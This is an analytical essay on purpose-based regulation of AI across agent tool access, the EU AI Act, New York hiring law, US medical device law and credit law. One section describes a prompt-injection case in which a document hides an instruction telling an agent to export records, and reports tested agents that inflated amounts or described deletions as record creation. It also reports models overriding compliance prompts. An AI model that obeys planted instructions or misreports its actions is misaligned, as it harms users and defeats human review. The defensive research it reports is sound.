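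The purpose tags that President Obama's science advisers recommended in 2014 work in much the same way and share the main weakness of these systems, which is that the software accepts the declared purpose without checking it. A billing clerk who opens a neighbour's file under "billing" gets the same access whether or not there is a bill to send. As Tschantz and colleagues point out, these systems assume that someone has already worked out which behaviour belongs to which purpose. One method they review tests the declaration by comparing each request with earlier requests for the same purpose and flagging unusual ones. It might flag a clerk who opened two hundred files in an evening, but not one who opened a single file, because that looks like ordinary work.

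### Checking an AI agent against its instructions

AI agents make a declared purpose even less reliable because the agent, not the person, sends the requests. An agent usually has broad permissions so that it can do many jobs. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise some records, and a document it reads might contain a hidden instruction to export them all. Ordinary access control would allow the export because the agent has permission to export records.

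*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes taking the purpose from the user's request, and defines intent as what the user asked for rather than what they privately had in mind. A gateway between the agent and its tools turns each request into a short-lived "certificate" that lists the kinds of action the request justifies, the records it covers and the largest effect it allows. The gateway ignores attachments, web pages and the agent's earlier output when it writes the certificate, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

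The gateway then hides every tool that the request doesn't require, so an agent asked for a summary never sees the export tool. The gateway also checks the contents of each call. If the user asked for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent tries to create one for 2,350, the call should fail. Risky actions wait as drafts for a human to approve. A certificate can only narrow the agent's existing permissions, so a mistaken one can't give the agent new access.

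Zhu and Wang tested the system with three older models that anyone can download: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model both wrote the certificates and chose the actions. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system carried out no unsafe action, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts, which a tired reviewer might have approved. In 24 drafts the agent had inflated an amount, and in the other 16 it had described another action, such as a deletion, as creating a record.

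The system was much worse at ordinary work. It completed none of the 108 harmless trials outright. It produced a draft for review in 36, and most of the rest failed because the model filled in the tool call incorrectly. Zhu and Wang later applied a stricter check to the recorded trials, which would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also 21 of the 36 useful ones. They wrote that check after seeing the failures, so it may not work as well on new tasks.

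A separate test helps to explain these results. The models identified the general kind of action a user wanted, such as reading or deleting, in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records it covered in only 18% to 58%. Newer models may well do better, but the gap suggests that a purpose is much easier to recognise in outline than precisely enough to enforce.

Zhu and Wang wrote the tasks and the correct answers themselves, and no real users or reviewers took part. They didn't run the models on the underlying gateway without certificates, so it is unknown how much the certificates contributed to the absence of unsafe actions. In an earlier test with scripted requests, the gateway carried out no unsafe actions even without certificates.

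The certificate describes the task but doesn't cover the decision that follows. If a loan officer asks for a summary of an applicant's shopping, the gateway will let the agent read the receipts and write the summary, and it can't detect that the officer will then refuse the loan. Zhu and Wang accept that a certificate doesn't show what happens to data after the agent returns it. Their system protects a user from an agent that exceeds its instructions, whereas most purpose-based limits are meant to protect other people from the user.

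### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A regulator can therefore establish the purpose by reading what the provider wrote, without guessing at motives. This suits a product with one use. If a company advertises a program for ranking job applicants, it will struggle to argue later that it meant the program for something else.

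The provider of a high-risk system must also prepare for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from ordinary human behaviour. But this duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because some employers will foreseeably use it to rank applicants.

General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so the Act regulates them separately. Their providers must keep technical documentation, tell the companies that build on a model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure their models against attack. These duties have applied to new models since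 August 2025, and they don't depend on how customers use the model.

Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, an employer that buys a general office chatbot and sets it up to rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system, and the chatbot company stops being the provider of that system. The chatbot company must still give the employer the information and technical help needed to comply, unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

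This arrangement gives the duties to the organisation that knows the use, but it works best when the purpose changes at an identifiable moment. A recruiter who pastes six CVs into the chatbot and asks for the best three has not bought or reconfigured anything, and the employer may never hear about it. The exception also gives the chatbot company a reason to forbid high-risk uses in its terms, whether or not it enforces the ban. If the company advertises the chatbot for any office task, the employer could argue that hiring was an intended purpose, which would make the chatbot company the provider. These arguments remain untested because the duties for high-risk hiring systems have not yet taken effect.

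### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them independently audited each year for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

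An employer can change whether the law applies without changing its software. The law applies if the employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and the interview and a written test 30% each. If the employer then cuts the score to 33% and raises the interview to 34%, the law no longer applies, provided that nobody uses the score to overrule the interviewers. Few employers record their reasoning this precisely, so in practice whether the law applies depends on how they choose to describe it.

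For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for evidence of compliance a few months after the law took effect. Posing as job seekers, the students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. After checking, the researchers counted 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice. The sample was drawn partly from employers already known to have published audits, so the true rate may have been lower. But the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

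These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

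The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. An audit divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and kept it private. These clients had a reason to withhold a bad result, since it could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

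Audits are still rarely published. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit made public by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

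The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. With more staff, the department should miss fewer defects in published audits, but reading them won't reveal an employer that has decided the law doesn't cover it.

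### Whether clearer triggers would help

Wright and colleagues would take most of this discretion away from employers. They suggest that the law should cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They describe this as tying the law to the system's purpose, though in practice an inspector would look at its output. Like the ban on doctors' referrals to their own practices, the rule would depend on a fact that an outsider can check rather than on someone's reasoning. Two employers with the same tool would have the same duties, and an employer known to use the tool would clearly be in violation if its audit were missing.

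The same change would help with the US federal test ("principal basis") and Colorado's ("materially influences"), because both require someone to judge how much an output mattered.

A clearer trigger has drawbacks, though. A spreadsheet that adds up applicants' test marks also produces a ranking, so its owner might have to pay for an audit every year. Companies could also avoid the rule by using a language model to describe applicants without scoring them. If it praises one faintly and another warmly, a busy recruiter will understand which to interview. Extending the rule to written assessments would close this gap, but might cover every chatbot that summarises a CV.

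Laws can also regulate the outcome. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe changes to Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that require notices about AI and forbid its discriminatory use in employment decisions. An employer gains less from describing a tool as unimportant if the law also forbids the discrimination it causes. But applicants usually see only their own rejection, so a pattern of discrimination may stay hidden unless someone collects the figures, as New York's audits were supposed to do.

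None of these changes would help a regulator find out whether an employer uses a tool. The New York department has promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which should help with a product the company has bought and installed. It would help less with the recruiter who puts six CVs into a chatbot, because they have no product to demonstrate and may have deleted the conversation.

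## Medical AI

Two laws, both written long before people could enter medical records into a chatbot, cover most medical AI in the United States. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 restricts by type of data, limiting how health records can be used. Federal device law restricts by purpose. Under it, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends for a medical use.

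### Health data under HIPAA

HIPAA applies to health insurers, the clearinghouses that process medical bills, and any doctor or hospital that bills electronically, as nearly all do. It also applies to their "business associates", meaning companies that handle patients' data for them. These organisations may use identifiable health data without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and their own operations, such as checking the quality of care. Most other uses need the patient's written authorisation, with exceptions such as public health and court orders.

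A hospital that wants a language model to type up clinic letters can send them to an AI company that signs a business associate agreement, which limits what the company may do with the letters and requires it to protect them. If a doctor pastes one of these letters into a public chatbot whose provider has not signed such an agreement, the hospital has probably broken the law, however good the doctor's reason.

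If the patient pastes the letter into that chatbot, HIPAA doesn't apply, because it covers neither the patient nor a chatbot company dealing directly with the public. Ohm identified this gap in older American privacy laws, and state laws such as Washington's fill it only in some places.

HIPAA's permitted purposes are also broad. "Payment" includes an insurer's judgment about whether a treatment is medically necessary, so an insurer may run a patient's records through a model and refuse to pay for an operation based on the model's output. HIPAA requires the insurer to keep the records secure and to use no more of them than it needs, but sets no standard for the model's accuracy.

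A hospital can also take records outside HIPAA by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, as long as it doesn't know of a way to identify the patient from the rest. Lermen and colleagues identified people from their writing, which suggests that removing these identifiers from a long free-text letter protects the patient less well than it used to.

### Intended use under device law

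Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that the FDA doesn't typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing.

The FDA determines a device's intended use mainly from the maker's labelling and advertising, although it can also consider the device's design and how the maker sells it. Under FDA regulations, a cleared device doesn't acquire a new intended use merely because its maker knows that doctors are using it for something else. The EU AI Act's "intended purpose" works in a similar way.

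The table shows how the two laws treat four uses of what could be the same language model.

| Use | HIPAA | Device law |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's software types up clinic letters | Applies | Usually not a device |
| A hospital's software tells doctors how to treat a patient with sepsis | Applies | Device |
| A phone app that its maker advertises as diagnosing illness from symptoms | Usually doesn't apply | Device |
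| Someone asks a general chatbot about a pain in their chest | Doesn't apply | Usually not a device if the provider claims no medical purpose |

Neither law covers the last use, although the person asking may be deciding whether to call an ambulance.

A medical claim can turn the same model into a medical device. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined an Android app for tracking blood pressure, with an estimated 5 million or more downloads. Its "AI Doctor" ran on GPT-4 and offered a choice of five characters, each labelled an expert in a different field of medicine. When a tester reported chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the AI Doctor suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. It didn't mention a possible blood clot in the lung, which can be fatal.

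The AI Doctor app showed a warning when first opened that it was no substitute for professional advice. Freyer and colleagues conclude that it was still a medical device because of its claimed medical purpose. ChatGPT ran on the same model, but its maker sold it as a general assistant and the FDA didn't regulate it as a device. The AI Doctor had no approval as a device in the US or the EU, and neither did the 15 other health products based on language models that Freyer and colleagues list. Some of these, such as a note-taking program, may not have needed it. But the AI Doctor had been available since June 2023, so a clear medical claim doesn't guarantee that a regulator will act.

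### The exemption for clinical decision support

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The software must pass four tests:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
3. It is meant to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
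4. It is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first test is a data-based limit in a purpose-based law. A model that analyzes an X-ray fails it, but one that analyzes the radiologist's written report can pass, even if both suggest the same diagnosis. The third test excludes software for patients, regardless of its output.

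The FDA explains how it interprets these tests in non-binding guidance. In its 2022 guidance, the agency interpreted "recommendations" narrowly. Software could offer a doctor several reasonable treatments, but it counted as a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment. To avoid this, a developer might have had to add inferior options.

The FDA relaxed this position in revised guidance on 6 January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software passes the other tests. The statute is unchanged, so the FDA could later return to the stricter approach without new legislation. Software for emergencies still falls outside the exemption, because a doctor who must act within minutes has no time to review its reasoning.

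The fourth test is hard to apply to language models. A model can cite a guideline and give reasons for its advice, but those reasons may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. A doctor can still check whether the guideline supports the advice, which may be all the test requires.

A company could sell one model to family doctors as an unregulated adviser and to emergency departments as a regulated device, changing only the instructions and the marketing. The model could give the same advice in both places, so the family doctors' version would have to avoid acting like the regulated version.

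### An experiment with GPT-4 and Llama 3

In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether a prompt could keep a model within the exemption. They used the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. The prompt told each model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorisation. It also told the model that it could help a health professional but not replace or direct their judgment, and that it would break the rules if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

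The researchers wrote scenarios set in cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, they first asked the models about preventive care for an imaginary patient, then about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each type of request.

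| Request | GPT-4 responses that broke the rules | Llama 3 responses that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3's record on preventive care overstates how well it followed the rules. In four responses, it began to give device-like advice, then replaced the text with an apology and a refusal. The intern's plea was meant to make both models break the rules more often, but they did so less often than in the plain emergencies.

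Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept for Llama 3. Their table lists aspirin as the model's recommendation for both anaphylaxis and an opioid overdose. GPT-4 recommended the standard treatments, which are adrenaline for anaphylaxis and naloxone for an opioid overdose.

The experiment shows that a developer who intended to stay within the exemption could not have relied on a prompt to do so. It doesn't show that either model was legally a device, since that depends on the maker's intentions. The legal boundary also fits some emergencies badly. Telling a bystander to give naloxone to someone who has stopped breathing may save that person's life, but it breaks the rules in the prompt. A newer model might follow the prompt more faithfully, but it would then have to withhold that advice.

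Less dramatic questions can also take a model beyond its purpose. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) give an example under EU law in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*. A maker sells a language model that helps family doctors spot lung cancer on X-rays. One doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess instead, and it answers. The product now covers other lung diseases, for which the maker may never have assessed the risks. Onitiu and colleagues want makers to first identify who will use the model and what they are likely to ask, then use this to define its intended use.

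Weissman and colleagues suggest that developers could find better ways to confine a model to its approved use, or that the FDA could authorise models for general decision support without tying them to a particular condition. They acknowledge that nobody knows how best to test a product with such a broad use.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA took up that problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper it released on 18 August 2026. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

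The agency proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from only providing information, through directing the user towards an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of how risk varies with use. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose is high-risk, even though both are just text on a screen. For software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

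The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The agency also asks how to treat conversations that begin with general information and move towards instructions. This approach is more realistic than judging purpose by the maker's advertising, because it takes account of what the software tells people.

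The other main proposal concerns testing. Developers usually test medical software on a representative sample of inputs, but *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA thinks generative AI may accept too many different inputs for this to be practical. The agency is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach, loosely modelled on medical exams, which do not cover every patient a trainee might meet.

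The assessment would have two stages:

- **Benchmarking** would test the product outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements, which include recognising emergencies, staying within scope when a user pushes for more, calculating doses and understanding different accents. Refusing too many legitimate questions would also count as a failure.
- **Clinical confirmation** would test it under realistic conditions. A developer might run it on past patients' records, or alongside real care with its outputs hidden from the doctors. Only some products would need a forward-looking clinical study.

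The FDA would assess the finished product, as the maker configures it, rather than the general-purpose model it is built on. A small company that uses someone else's model may not know how the provider trained it or when the provider will change it. The agency therefore suggests that providers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for its reviewers to consult when a device maker applies. Filing would not count as approval of the model for any medical use.

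The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics helps companies get devices cleared, so it has an interest in a cheaper route to market. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) writes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it, and that the monitoring might require new legal powers. Patients would also bear the risk of any fault that monitoring finds late.

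The two axes may help the FDA decide how closely to examine a device, but they don't determine which products are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a critical question for many developers and says formal policy could be months or years away. Until then, a chatbot could give highly directive advice about chest pain and still be left off the grid because its provider makes no medical claim.

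There is also little experience with regulated products that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The two sources may be defining regulated use differently. According to Innolitics, UpDoc's model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical content, so the product's purpose is built into the software and doesn't depend on a prompt.

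### Rival comments on the proposal

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want makers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. A family doctor can't test a model on thousands of cases before using it. But the maker of the lung cancer tool can't predict which doctor will ask about an abscess, so it would have to either restrict the questions or monitor them. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for oversight based on risk.

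Business groups are more worried about unclear categories. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but wants the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device at all. It also wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise describe similar products differently. It warns that if a small change in the description led to much heavier duties, makers would design their products around the category boundary rather than the risk. New York City's hiring law already gives employers a similar incentive.

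The Chamber also objects to treating software for patients as riskier merely because patients use it. It compares a tool that gives someone information to discuss at their next appointment with one that tells them to change their medication now. The distinction is fair, but the FDA has a reason to consider the user as well as the output. A patient probably won't notice some errors that a doctor may catch, such as a suggested dose that is ten times too high.

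The Chamber prefers to test performance on defined tasks, and dislikes the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. Task-based testing gives clearer results for a product with a narrow job, but it is less useful for a model that answers whatever a doctor types, because the list of tasks has no obvious end. Comparing AI to humans also raises a legal problem, because states license doctors while the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over software that can perform a doctor's duties.

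### Illinois's limit on AI therapy

Some states have begun to restrict such software through their power to license professionals. In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

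The Act restricts AI by purpose and does not list sensitive data. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent before using it in a recorded or transcribed session. With that consent, they could use AI to transcribe a client's most private thoughts, whereas using a chatbot only to ask how the client had slept could break the law if the purpose was therapy. The state's professional regulator investigates complaints and can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

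Unlike federal device law, the Act gives developers no route to approval. Even if a company ran a successful clinical trial of an AI therapist, it couldn't offer the product in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducted the therapy. According to Mondaq, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by November 2025, but none for a mental health condition.

The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so how a company describes its product can still affect whether the Act applies. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the maker of the mental health app Earkick had stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and now called it a chatbot for self-care. A user talking to it about depression might not have noticed any difference.

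### Declared purpose as a trigger

Declared purpose works best as a trigger for regulation when a company has to declare one to sell its product. A hospital is unlikely to buy a sepsis tool from a company that won't say the tool is for sepsis. Once the company says so, the FDA can ask for evidence and use the claim to decide what to test.

The provider of a general chatbot doesn't need to claim a medical purpose, because people will ask the chatbot about their health anyway. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that general-purpose models come with statements that they are not for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for that purpose. Those statements help keep the provider outside device law without changing the answers people receive. They may even discourage openness, because a provider that tests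 its chatbot on medical questions and advertises the results comes closer to claiming a medical purpose than one that keeps quiet.

The Jerusalem Post reported in June 2026 that the American Medical Association had asked Congress to, among other things, stop general-purpose chatbots from diagnosing illnesses without FDA approval. Such a rule would depend on what the chatbot does, so a provider couldn't avoid it with a disclaimer. But it would need a workable definition of diagnosis. A chatbot that told someone with crushing chest pain that it could not comment on possible causes would comply with the rule, but might delay their call for an ambulance.

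The FDA's idea of directiveness could be a better test of which products are devices, if Congress or the agency adopted it for that purpose. An inspector could give a chatbot a standard set of symptoms and score how specific and personal its advice was, without interpreting the provider's marketing or learning why real users ask. The agency would still have to set a threshold for directiveness and allow for urgent advice that people should get from any source. It could begin with advice to start, stop or change a medicine, where a mistake can do serious harm and the person usually has time to ask a pharmacist.

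## Financial AI

Lending is a good place to apply purpose-based limits because a lender can hardly deny that refusing a loan is a credit decision, whereas a chatbot company can stay outside medical device law by making no medical claim. It is also probably the oldest area in which such limits have worked for automated decisions about people. Lenders were already scoring applicants by formula when Congress rewrote the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The Act lets them count an applicant's age in an "empirically derived" scoring system if the system is statistically sound.

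### Permissible purposes for a credit report

Credit bureaus gather records of people's debts and payments from many lenders and sell them as reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limits the purposes for which anyone may buy one. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* lists the only circumstances in which a bureau may release a report. They include a credit application, employment, insurance underwriting, some government licences and benefits, a court order and the person's own written instructions. A vaguer entry covers any other "legitimate business need" in a transaction the consumer starts.

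The Act also addresses false declarations. Under the U.S. Code (2023), a buyer must identify itself, certify its purpose and promise to use the report for nothing else. The bureau must make a reasonable effort to verify a new buyer's identity and stated uses, and must refuse the sale if it has good grounds to doubt them. A company that resells reports must name the end user to the bureau and make the same checks. Purpose-based databases usually accept what the user declares, but the Act makes a second company legally responsible for checking it. The check is still much better at catching a fake lender than an employee of a real lender who looks up a neighbour.

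Some purposes carry extra conditions. An employer needs the applicant's written permission to obtain a report, and must normally give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The Act also has a data-based limit. A bureau may give a lender medical information only if it is relevant to the loan and the applicant consents in writing to that specific use, with an exception for medical debts reported in coded form.

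The Act might not cover the loan refusal based on grocery purchases. Its definition of a consumer report excludes a company's records of its own dealings with a customer, so the list of purposes would probably not apply to a supermarket that passed its receipts straight to a lender. It probably would apply to a data broker that collected receipts from many shops and sold them for judging loan applicants.

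### A rule about the decision

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to a refusal of credit whether the lender relied on a credit report, a receipt or intuition. It forbids lenders to discriminate in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights.

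Lenders must also give specific reasons when they refuse an applicant, or offer to supply them. They normally have 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. A statement that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards is too vague. Specific reasons let people correct mistakes in their records, and having to give them means the lender must know why its model refused someone.

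This is harder with a model that weighs hundreds of purchases at once. Software can estimate how much each input contributed to a score, but different methods can rank the inputs differently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that writes most of the rules under the Act, publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders using AI or complex models that they could not rely on the checklist when its reasons were inaccurate. For example, if an applicant's score fell because of cigarettes and energy drinks, a lender could not give "insufficient income" as the reason.

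On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for an adverse credit decision. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that a new circular in May 2026 again held such lenders fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and its regulation, so it survived the withdrawal, though lenders had less official help in interpreting it.

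### Customer data under Gramm-Leach-Bliley

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 regulates finance by category of data rather than by purpose of use. It covers the non-public personal information that banks and other financial companies hold about their customers. These companies must explain their privacy practices, keep the information secure and, in many cases, let customers opt out before sharing it with unaffiliated companies. The category includes almost anything a lender obtains about someone to provide a financial service, so a receipt in a loan file gets protection that the same receipt would not get at the supermarket.

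The Act places few limits on decisions. A bank can run its own customers' payment histories through an inaccurate model, refuse half of those customers, and still comply fully. The opt-out doesn't prevent this, because the data never leave the bank. It also mostly doesn't apply to sharing within a corporate group, which matters for a conglomerate like the one Lee and colleagues studied, where a supermarket and a card issuer have the same owner.

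The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has the opposite gap, since it does not protect customers if a thief copies their loan files. American finance needs both kinds of law, and Congress passed them separately.

### The end of the effects test

A lender can disadvantage one ethnic group without meaning to. From 1977 the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act addressed this through an "effects test", or disparate-impact liability. A practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend it by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less unequal practice would have met that need about as well.

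The CFPB abolished the disparate-impact test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a rule it published in April 2026. An executive order of April 2025 had told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July.

The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the statutes. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, relying heavily on the Act's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase that describes a result. The credit statute forbids lenders only to "discriminate" on the basis of listed traits, which the CFPB reads as a reference to intent. The agency also worries that the disparate-impact test makes lenders consider race when they design their policies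 and burdens developers whose models might extend credit to more people.

Opponents, who wrote most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal, cited a 1976 Senate report saying that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also cited the statute's section on punitive damages, under which courts consider how far a violation was intentional. They argued that this would be pointless if every violation had to be intentional. The CFPB answered that intent comes in degrees, and that a committee's report cannot supply words missing from the statute. The CFPB's textual argument seems stronger than its policy argument, for which it offered little evidence.

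The change shifts the legal test for AI lending from a decision's effect to the lender's aim, which is much harder to observe. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a proxy, for example by adding postcodes to keep out an ethnic group. But if a model learns from its training data that buying halal meat predicts missed payments, an applicant would have to prove that someone at the lender chose or kept the variable in order to exclude Muslims, because the training algorithm has no motive.

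The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and faces two lawsuits. Housing and community groups filed one in May with several private companies. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), some of the companies offer services that help lenders detect bias in machine-learning models. Those companies have a commercial interest in the old test. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

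The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the other lawsuit in October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from a legal group that represents them, quotes a colleague of Rouzer's as saying that credit discrimination persists in "new and disguised ways" in AI-enhanced products. The announcement's figures concern lending in general, such as higher mortgage refusal rates for applicants of colour with similar credit scores and incomes, so they provide little evidence on whether AI reduces or worsens discrimination.

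Lenders still have to consider the effects of their models for now, because the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and some states have their own rules. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the industry's complaint that New Jersey's version pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A card issuer in a state without such a rule has much more freedom than a mortgage lender in New Jersey, even if they run the same model.

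### Guidance on bank models

American bank regulators also supervise the models themselves. Under guidance issued in 2011, they expected banks to check that a model's design was sound, compare its predictions with what happened, and have people independent of its developers challenge it. The three main banking agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

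The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principles of testing and monitoring but is explicitly unenforceable, and the OCC says it will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also notes that a practice suited to one bank may not suit another that uses a model for a different purpose.

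The agencies' guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. A bank therefore has guidance on validating a conventional statistical model that scores credit applicants, but not a language model that reads the same applications. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, but until they act on it, the older and simpler technology has more detailed guidance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers both cases because it applies to a credit decision however the bank reaches it.

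### Credit scoring in the EU

Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score. This rule covers individuals but not companies. Lenders that deploy such a system, including private ones, will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

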